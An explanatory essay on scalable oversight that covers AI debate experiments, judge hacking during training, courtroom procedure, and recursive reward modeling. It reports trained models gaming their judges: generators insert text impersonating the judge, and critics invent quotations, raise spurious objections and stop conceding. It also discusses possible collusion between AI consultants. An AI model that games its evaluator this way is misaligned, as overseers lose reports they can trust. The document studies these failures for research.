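Debate improved verdicts in three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. In the three where it helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic has this advantage and the judge checks the criticism. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, these results can't establish which matters more.

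Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. The size of the gain is less certain, because a simpler prompt for the judge cut it from 14.0 points to 7.3 in the larger Qwen pairing. In the discussion of a follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a reader also objected that macro-F1 can favour debate even if the verdicts are random, because it rewards judges who say yes and no about equally often. The researchers replied that plain accuracy had risen by 10.9, 10.8 and 7.6 points in the three pairings.

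The follow-up added mathematics problems. On these, the gpt-oss judge was five points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, although it had gained nothing on code. But its macro-F1 was just as high when it saw only the solution as when it saw a debate, so debate probably only avoided the harm of a one-sided defence. In the three successful pairings, debate also beat this stricter baseline, with macro-F1 scores 15 to 19 points above those of a judge that saw only the solution.

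The judges also depended on the critic more than the table suggests, because the table counts checking only in correct verdicts. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accepted the critic's answer without checking it.

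Rebuttals brought no measurable improvement. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation. The reader who questioned macro-F1 thought this was no longer adversarial debate, because a critic who is free to agree works more like a grader's assistant.

### How training wears down a judge

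Judge hacking begins in training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. A model that is only prompted has had no such practice. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on primary-school arithmetic problems, with the approval of a fixed AI judge as the reward and no critic. In one typical case, the judge's approval of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

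Some of the accepted mistakes were very simple. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the best judge accepted the answer. That judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest model in the study. It accepted 16% of the smallest model's wrong answers at the start of training and nearly half by the end.

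Wang found that better judges were fooled less badly. The gap in ability between judge and model did not clearly predict how fast the hacking progressed, but nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that are much less capable than the models they judge.

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then achieved a significant improvement in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), with debates about stories that the judge could not read. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that the judge became more accurate as debaters grew more skilled, but not as lone consultants grew more skilled. The debaters defended assigned answers, so, like the pixel game, the experiment did not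 test whether training produces honesty.

### A generator, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the DeepMind blog post, tested this more directly. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. The task was competition mathematics, and each round went as follows:

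1. The generator reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

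One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers kept the true answers out of debate training and used them only to measure what was happening.

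They compared debate with two other ways of training the generator. In one, the same judge marked solutions without a critic. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the true one, which shows roughly how well training can go when the reward makes no mistakes. On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

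(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45.

The two-point gain is small and is based on three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the chance that debate peaks higher at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because their method treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

After the peak, the generator trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the impersonation did not become common, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks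 and stop training there, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that briefly reaches a high score.

Some of this stability might come from slower training, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the generator. A second test fits that explanation less well. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. This weaker judge held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the generator could also answer the critique. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. This may explain why rebuttals had no effect in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, whose successful judges could already check a solution on their own.

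In another test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

### Critics can hack the judge too

The first versions of the game failed because they didn't limit the length of critiques. Critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge was inclined to believe whoever wrote more, as the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments seem to have been. Limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance between critic and generator. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default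 unless something restrains the players.

The critics were still dishonest under these limits. They were instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but later they rarely conceded because conceding earned no reward. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capitals. They invented quotations from the solution when arguing to the weakened judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a lying critic in principle, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which might also stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

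The researchers froze the generator and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from. Either way, the critic could not easily convey what it had learned to the judge, which counts against a strong truth advantage with this judge, even on questions with definite answers.

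Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors from the same year. In that experiment, the generator also became more accurate, but judge hacking got worse. Critics learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, some critics first called the solution correct and then called it wrong in their final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

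Problem difficulty probably explains part of this contrast. The model that Wells and co-authors trained could already solve most of their problems, so they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, and inventing one may be the only way to win. DeepMind's problems were harder, so its critics had more real errors to point out, and their critiques were limited to 150 words. The experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The generator could improve in both experiments because reinforcement learning compares attempts. Even a judge that rejects most solutions gives useful feedback if it rejects incorrect solutions more often than correct ones.

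It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than having no critic.

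The two results may not conflict, because selection can only pick from critiques that a model already writes, while training can teach it new ones. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main analysis, its debaters had no private reasoning, and its judges answered in a single token. A generator trained for longer might learn to beat a fixed critic, and only then would it be worth continuing to train the critic.

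### Stronger debaters and cooperative ones

These experiments had modest gaps between debaters and judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap widens. They had models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or see through an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G is the overseer's rating in the game and H the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

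1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the debaters oppose each other. They consider it promising because a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. However, the judge's rating did not rise on every set of questions, and the experiment assumed that the debaters would oppose each other rather than collude.

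They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability if the overseer could use a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. Debate succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the next best game, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer. Debate has a much higher baseline, however, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. By this estimate, the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The estimate extrapolates from fitted lines and assumes that the links in the chain are independent, so it is weak evidence about real systems.

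A weak judge that can't tell which of two experts is right might do better if the experts first try to resolve their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult exam questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI consultants start with different answers. In each round, they look for the premise or step on which they disagree, and each one either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer.

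The test included only questions on which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right, so 49.2% is about what picking between their answers at random would give. The gain is large, but it depends on honest consultants. When they reach agreement, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, even when it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Training could undermine that assumption, because consultants rewarded for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts would have a reason to agree on whatever sounds best. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum to prevent this kind of collusion.

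### What the answer key was for

Like the human experiments, these all used questions with known answers, but they relied on those answers to different degrees. DeepMind's debate training did not use them, so in principle the same procedure could run on plans for a lake. A developer could still notice some of the failures there, such as a critic that wins nearly every debate or a plan containing a fake verdict from the judge. But the researchers needed the true answers to learn that accuracy had peaked and was falling while the reward rose, and that a limit of 150 words was enough to prevent a collapse. Without known answers, a developer training on fisheries plans would have to guess the limit.

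Mathematics and code also make the judge's work easier, because a judge can redo a disputed sum or trace a program on a test input. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the successful judges did this kind of checking almost every time they were right. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell merely plausible arguments from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

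Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate, which requires a set of solutions that someone has already marked. They list long-horizon planning as one intended use but did not test it, and a fifteen-year forecast can't be marked until the fifteen years have passed. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress against the verdicts of a more powerful model. This could show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's, but not whether the verdicts of either are correct.

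## What courts show about truth-finding by opposing advocates

Courts have to settle disputes without a known correct answer to check against, and in many countries they rely on opposing advocates. In adversarial procedure, the tradition of England and the United States, the parties gather and present the evidence, and a judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, which prevails in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, the court does most of the gathering and questioning. AI debate follows the adversarial model, while recursive reward modeling, in which a judge investigates with the help of AI assistants, is closer to the inquisitorial one.

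### Who questions the witness

Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes how continental and adversarial courts hear witnesses. A continental judge starts with a file that summarises what the witnesses know. The witness tells the story freely, the judge asks questions, and the parties then ask about anything the judge has left out. Neither side may coach the witness. In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after going over the testimony with them in the lawyer's office. The party's lawyer asks narrow questions, the opposing lawyer cross-examines, and the judge or jury mostly listens.

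One argument for the adversarial method is that it delays judgment. A judge who has read the file needs some theory of the case to ask sensible questions, and Damaska warns that the judge may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind for longer. Another argument is that partisans search harder than officials for facts that help their side. Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* also defends the system as a protection for individual rights, which would be a reason to keep it even if it were less accurate.

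Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, draws on nine years as a federal trial judge in New York to argue that opposing advocates are a poor way to find the truth. An advocate's job is to win, and on any day many of the lawyers in court can win only if the truth does not come out. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it can also make an honest witness look unreliable. Frankel points out that historians and doctors also look for facts, but do not use opposing advocates to find them. The judge can do little to help, because he "views the case from a peak of Olympian ignorance". A judge who breaks in with questions may expose one side's secret and never learn of the other's. Frankel began as an active questioner and interrupted less over the years. He acknowledges that much of his argument rests on observation and conversations with other judges.

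John Langbein argued for the German alternative in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). A German civil judge decides which witnesses to hear, questions them, and usually chooses a neutral expert, while the lawyers suggest lines of inquiry and argue about the results. Bryant, in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, quotes Langbein's view that the faith of American lawyers in cross-examination as an engine of truth is "nothing more than an article of faith". Confidence in the German method could also be called an article of faith, since nobody has a count of correct verdicts for either country. Damaska notes that a researcher would need to know what really happened in each case to make such a count.

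### Experiments with student judges and lawyers

In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested whether opposing advocates counteract a judge's bias, using a laboratory experiment in which they could control the evidence. According to Damaska, they wrote 50 statements about a tavern fight in which one man attacked another, who responded with force. Half suggested lawful self-defence and half suggested excessive force. College students acted as judges, and the researchers led some to expect a guilty defendant. Some judges heard two people read the statements, one for each side, and others heard one person read all 50.

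Biased judges found the defendant guilty more often when one person read all the evidence than when opposing advocates presented it. Judges without the bias reached similar verdicts either way. Unlike the consultant in the AI debate experiments, the lone reader presented both sides, so the biased judges seem to have been affected by how the same evidence was presented.

Damaska objects that this result has little to do with accuracy. The researchers had no independent way of knowing whether the defendant was guilty, so the biased judges who convicted him may have been right. The judges also had to take every statement as true, which made the exercise more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. And they were passive under both procedures, whereas a real inquisitorial judge asks the questions.

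The group later tested how hard advocates search for facts. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a similar case. The students bought facts with points they otherwise wanted to keep, and each further fact took more points. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on a verdict for their client. The researchers told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

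Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. They then bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. Partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. When Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs, the judge would have received the following mixtures of evidence:

| Share of discovered facts favouring side A | Both lawyers neutral | Only A's lawyer partisan | Both lawyers partisan |
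|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. A partisan who had the weaker case and faced a partisan opponent bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them helpful. The partisan with the stronger case stopped at 17, about 13 of them helpful. If each presents only the helpful facts, the judge hears 7 against 13, or roughly 35% to 65%.

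Lind and colleagues see a benefit in this when the first facts found are unrepresentative, because the extra search compensates for bad luck. When the first facts are representative, the extra search misleads the judge. If three-quarters of the sound evidence suggests that the altered fish will ruin the lake, two diligent advocates could still leave the judge thinking the question is much more open. AI debaters that always search equally hard would not produce this effect by stopping early, but equal word limits could produce a stronger one, since each side will fill its space whatever the balance of the evidence.

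The experiment also gave no evidence that adversaries uncover more facts overall, since every type of pair presented about 18 to 20 different facts. But the students worked in separate cubicles and never answered each other, so the experiment did not test rebuttal, which is a large part of what debate is supposed to add.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues ran an experiment in 2000 in which each dispute had a right answer, and the party who deserved to lose was hiding a fact that would have revealed it. In adversarial sessions, the parties controlled how the facts came out and a passive referee decided the case. In inquisitorial sessions, the referee investigated. When only the undeserving party knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial referees uncovered more and decided more accurately. When the deserving party had a clue about what the opponent was hiding, the adversarial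 procedure did better.

This is probably the most useful courtroom experiment for judging AI debate, because it shows what the honest side must know. Two copies of one model have learned the same things, so an honest debater should often have the clue it needs. It would lack that clue if the flaw were obfuscated or the dishonest debater were a stronger system. If neither debater knows that the altered fish eat the wrong animals, neither procedure can uncover it.

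Thibaut and Walker themselves came to doubt that one procedure suits every dispute. Sevier, in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes their later theory, which separates "cognitive conflicts" about what is true from conflicts of interest. For disputes about the truth, they recommended giving a disinterested third party control of the evidence. They favoured control by the parties when interests clash and a sense of fair treatment matters most.

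### Three models of interested parties

Economists have tried to work out when self-interested parties will reveal the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume that a party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a company that breeds the altered fish has a laboratory report grading their risk from 1 (lowest) to 5, and the agency knows the report exists.

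1. If the grade is 1, the company shows the report.
2. The agency therefore knows that silence means a grade of 2 or worse. A company with a 2 is better off showing it.
3. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 4, so only a company with a 5 stays silent, and the agency knows why.

A sufficiently suspicious judge can thus learn the truth from a single biased source, and competition helps a less suspicious one. Suppose that the company and a rival both have the report, and the agency believes whatever they show it without wondering what is missing. If the agency is about to make a decision that the full report would not support, one of the two would prefer the correct decision and can get it by showing the agency the full report. This works only if their interests are opposed on every possible mistake and the one the mistake would hurt has the evidence.

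In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) allows for parties who may not have the evidence, and shows that adversarial procedure is better even if an investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the fish are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company obtains proof of the truth 80% of the time and a critic 40%, and each shows the proof only if it helps their case.

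The judge sees no proof 20% of the time if the fish are safe and 60% of the time if they are dangerous. When there is no proof, danger is therefore three times as likely as safety, and the judge should rule against the company. That ruling is wrong only when the fish are safe and the company has no proof, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. If the judge instead investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, the judge has to guess in the other 40% of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the judge errs in 20% of all cases.

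The gain comes from placing the burden of proof on the party more likely to have proof, so in this example it vanishes if the two are equally well informed. It also depends on a judge who knows how well informed each party is and draws the right conclusion when a party offers no proof. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, found that their referees did not reason as Shin's model assumes. When the decisive fact stayed hidden, adversarial referees were more inclined to split the money equally, and in a 2004 analysis of the data the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Neither the company nor the critic can obtain proof of the lake's state in year fifteen, so a judge like the one in Shin's model would be guessing under both procedures.

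In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask why anyone would pay two partisans instead of one impartial investigator. Suppose an agency is deciding on a project, and there may be evidence for it and evidence against it. Looking for either kind costs K and succeeds with probability x. The agency can verify the evidence but cannot observe effort, so it bases pay on its final decision. It decides for one side if it sees evidence only for that side, and keeps the status quo if it sees evidence for both or neither.

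Paying a lone investigator for leaving things as they are would reward idleness, so the agency pays w when the decision goes one way or the other. One search then earns the investigator xw − K on average, and two searches earn 2x(1 − x)w − 2K. The second search is worth making only if

x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K.

The problem is that the second search can cancel the first. An investigator who has found evidence for the project loses the reward by also finding evidence against it. If x is a half or more, no reward is large enough. An advocate does not have this problem, because each looks for evidence on one side and earns w only if the decision favours that side. The condition for each advocate is

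x(1 − x)w ≥ K.

With x = 0.4 and K = 1, the investigator needs a reward of at least 12.5 and expects to collect 6 for work that costs 2. The two advocates need rewards of about 4.2 each and together expect to collect 2, which just covers their costs. Debate training resembles this model because the debaters' reward also depends only on the verdict. The model gives a reason to train a separate critic even when one system could list both the merits and the dangers of a plan.

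All three models assume that the judge can verify the evidence, much as Irving and colleagues require that debaters cannot falsify the parts of a document they reveal. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) instead lets parties misrepresent evidence at a cost. In such models, a judge may still find the truth by averaging two exaggerated claims, but only if the judge can predict how much each side exaggerates.

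Even true evidence can mislead when each side picks its best piece. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the most favourable evidence from each party with one who takes the average of a neutral sample, and finds that neither method is always better. Suppose nine studies predict that algae will grow by 2% and a tenth predicts 30%. A judge who takes the midpoint of the two extremes gets 16%, while one who averages all ten studies gets about 5%. The average is the better summary if the tenth study is a fluke, but the worse one if the other nine share a mistake.

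Cross-examination may not solve the problem of hidden evidence. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something. Cross-examination tends to make decisions worse in their model unless there are safeguards, such as letting the opponent's side question the witness again. The result was similar in DeepMind's training experiment, where the weakened judge held up best when the generator could answer the critic.

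### What a trial has that a debate lacks

Lawyers argue for whoever hires them, whereas debaters in the original 2018 proposal choose their own answers. An assigned role can change what people believe. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret the evidence in their own case. Eigen and Listokin reported in 2012 that law students in a moot court competition still overrated their assigned side at the end, after most had worked on the case for more than 30 hours. Most debate experiments also assign sides, so this problem may apply to them more than to the original proposal. A trained critic that gets no reward for conceding is in a similar position to a lawyer.

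Debate between AI models has an advantage over most trials because the two sides can be more evenly matched. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits how much they can investigate. A poor defendant may face a prosecutor with far more money. Two copies of a model, by contrast, can have the same abilities and computing budget.

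Courts also make parties share evidence through discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other before trial. Frankel thinks wider discovery has helped, but lawyers can still keep quiet about many damaging facts. He proposed a rule that would make them report relevant evidence they did not plan to use, correct misleading omissions by their own witnesses, and ask questions designed to bring out the whole truth. He conceded that the rule might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". AI debaters have no such duty, so even if a developer gives both of them the same documents, one may notice something in them and say nothing.

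A witness who lies under oath risks prison for perjury even after the verdict, whereas the basic debate game has no penalty for a lie discovered later. But penalties in court have limits. The professional rules that Frankel criticised forbade lawyers to use false testimony "knowingly", and he observed that a lawyer's "capacity for ignorance is large". Perjury law also does little to constrain forecasts. An expert who says that a lake will stay healthy is giving an opinion, which is perjury only if the expert does not believe it.

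Rules of evidence keep some material from the jury because it may persuade more than it should. Limiting the length of critiques serves a similar purpose in debate training. Both can also exclude useful information, and Damaska thinks adversarial systems filter out a good deal of it.

The burden of proof determines which side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Criminal courts deliberately risk acquitting the guilty to avoid convicting the innocent, and Frankel writes that they acquit many more guilty people than they convict innocent ones. They are not trying to maximise the share of correct verdicts, so their error rate is a poor guide to whether argument favours truth. In a debate about the lake, a judge could require supporters to prove that the plan is safe, which would stop more harmful plans but also more harmless ones.

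### How courts handle harm that has not happened yet

Courts sometimes have to act before a harm occurs. A preliminary injunction is an order that stops someone from doing something until the court can decide the full case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to limit naval sonar that they said would injure whales off southern California. The United States Supreme Court held that an applicant for such an order must show four things:

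- The applicant is likely to win the case.
- The applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours the applicant.
- The order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court said this was too lenient and required that harm be likely. Read literally, that test gives little protection against unlikely disasters. A 10% chance of destroying a fishery worth $100 million is an expected loss of $10 million, but the destruction isn't likely. It is also hard to check whether an injunction was needed, because nobody sees what the forbidden action would have done.

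English courts assess damages for future loss differently. In *Mallett v McMonagle* (1970), Lord Diplock explained that a court treats a past event as certain once it is more probable than not, but values a future event according to its chance of happening. If an injured worker has a 30% chance of developing a condition that would cost £100,000, the court can award £30,000. The award will be wrong for almost every individual, who will lose either nothing or the full amount, but the errors cancel across many cases if the stated chances are accurate.

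A judge in a debate could do something similar by lowering a plan's score in proportion to the chance of collapse, instead of declaring one forecast correct. Training would then discourage unlikely harms too. But courts offer little evidence on whether their estimates of such chances are accurate. They usually award a single sum and close the case, so the judge who predicted a 30% chance seldom learns what happened to the worker.

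The accuracy of expert forecasts is easier to study when the question is whether a criminal will be violent again. ASU Now's *Implicit bias* (2016) describes the case of Randall Dale Adams, whom a Texas jury convicted of murdering a police officer. In 1977 the psychiatrist James Grigson told the jury that Adams would remain a menace if he lived, and Adams received a death sentence. A court later overturned the conviction, and Adams left prison in 1989. Grigson's profession found him guilty of unethical conduct in 1995, eighteen years after his testimony.

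Grigson also testified against Thomas Barefoot, whose appeal reached the Supreme Court in 1983 as *Barefoot v. Estelle*. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists' predictions of long-term violence were wrong about two times out of three. The majority allowed the testimony anyway, because it trusted cross-examination and opposing witnesses to expose unreliable forecasts. It was in effect assuming a truth advantage for a prediction that nobody in the courtroom could check.

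Later outcomes give little support to that trust. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, followed up 155 people whom prosecution experts had called a future danger. About 5% went on to commit a serious assault in prison. The figure exaggerates how wrong the experts would have been about people living freely, because prison limits the opportunities for violence and the organisation had a stake in the result. But most of these defendants would have spent decades in prison if the jury had spared them, so much of the forecast was about how they would behave there.

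Hiring an expert for each side does not necessarily correct such errors. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed sexually violent offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to see a greater risk of reoffending than those who believed they were working for the defence. The experts had the same case files, so the difference came from the supposed employer. A judge who hears two such experts sees more disagreement than the files justify, and averaging their estimates is correct only if they err by the same amount in opposite directions. A neutral expert appointed by the court, as in Germany, avoids this bias, but then nobody may have a strong reason to look for flaws in that expert's forecast.

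## How recursive reward modeling helps a person evaluate

A court-appointed expert helps the judge understand the evidence without arguing for either side. Recursive reward modeling gives AI assistants a similar job. Leike and colleagues propose training the assistants by the same method as the system they help to evaluate:

1. Choose a task that people can evaluate unaided, and train assistant 1 on it with a reward model fitted to their feedback.
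2. Train agent 2 on a harder task. Assistant 1 helps a person evaluate agent 2's work, and the person's verdicts train agent 2's reward model.
3. Use agent 2 as the assistant for evaluating agent 3, and continue in the same way.

An assistant might summarise long documents, look up background information, answer a smaller question the person sets, or interpret what is happening inside the new agent's network. Developers could train all the levels at once, and the assistants and the agent could be copies of one model.

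In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, including many who could never write a novel. In another example, the agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant checks whether the agent did the experiments correctly and whether the paper is clear, original and faithful to the results, much as peer reviewers do now.

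At higher levels, the assistants take over more of the evaluating from the person. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company whose chief executive could not do, or even assess, most of the work. The company still functions if each manager can assess the people directly below them.

### The two assumptions

The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from their feedback. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning models have already learned other concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as how cats look different from dogs. In the lake example, the model would have to learn that the agency wants a healthy fishery and not just a large catch. It could learn that perfectly and still recommend the altered fish, because it could know what the agency wants without knowing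 which plan will achieve it.

The other assumption, shared with ordinary reward modeling, is that outcomes are often easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the person also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. "Will the lake be healthy in year fifteen?" is a yes-or-no question, but the explanation for its answer would be a long causal story, the kind in which everyone can miss a flaw.

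The assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the agent's. If checking a fisheries plan required an assistant as capable as the planner, people would need equally capable help to train that assistant, and the chain of assistants would never reach a task people could evaluate alone. The assistants must also cover every aspect of the work that matters, because training can change a neglected aspect in any way.

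Mistakes can travel up the chain. If assistant 1 misreads the survey data, the person gives agent 2 the wrong feedback, and agent 2 later misleads the person about agent 3. As a simple illustration, suppose each level adds 2 percentage points of error and also passes on a times the error from the level below:

e(k) = a × e(k − 1) + 2, with e(1) = 2.

If a is 0.5, the error never exceeds 4 points, but if a is 1.5, it reaches 26 points by the fifth level. Leike and colleagues do not know which case is more realistic. They suggest that using several assistants, or training some to look for the others' mistakes, might keep errors small. If so, the safety argument resembles a proof by induction, in that people can trust the first assistant and each trustworthy assistant helps them train another.

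### Naming a plan's greatest weakness

In a simple two-level version, an agent proposes a plan x and an assistant names y, the plan's greatest weakness. The person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and then passes or fails the plan. Write φ(x, y) = 1 if the plan passes. A plan that survives every criticism exists when

∃x ∀y φ(x, y) = 1.

This is the same formula as for a two-move debate, with a person's judgment φ in place of the program H. Another assistant could look for a weakness in the criticism, which extends the formula just as another turn does in debate. Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about in this form, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the method works only if the assistant finds the worst weakness and the person judges it correctly. If the assistant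 says that the altered fish will eat the animals that control algae, and the person wrongly dismisses this as minor, φ is 1 and the plan passes.

Recursive reward modeling differs from debate mainly in how the assistant is rewarded. In debate, a critic is rewarded when the judge rules against its opponent. In recursive reward modeling, the person can grade the assistant's help separately, by asking whether a weakness it reported is real, and then use that help to grade the plan. Trainers can therefore reward an assistant for correctly reporting that a plan has no serious weakness, whereas the critics DeepMind trained stopped conceding because they got no reward for it. Assistants can also supply maps, statistics or working software instead of arguments, and the person can give a score instead of a pass or fail.

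The drawback of this flexibility is that an assistant with no opponent is in much the same position as a consultant. If it learns to write reports that merely sound right, no other system is rewarded for exposing it. Trainers would have to add a second assistant for that purpose.

### Assistants for the lake

An agency using this method on the lake plan might train the following assistants to help a person judge the planning agent.

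| Assistant's task | Feedback in training | Time until someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the survey data | An ecologist compares the summary with the original pages | Hours |
| Count the tiny animals in water samples | Laboratory counts | Days |
| Estimate how much the altered fish eat | Experiments in tanks | Months |
| Predict next summer's algae | Measurements the following summer | A year |
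| Name the plan's greatest weakness | A person's rating, using the assistants above | Immediately for some weaknesses, years for others |
| Predict the lake's health in year fifteen | The lake itself, or experts' opinions of the forecast | Fifteen years, or never |

The first four would be useful. If a judge learns from them that the altered fish eat twice as many of the tiny animals as native fish do, the judge has a reason to mark the plan down today. But somebody still has to work out how that will affect the lake over fifteen years.

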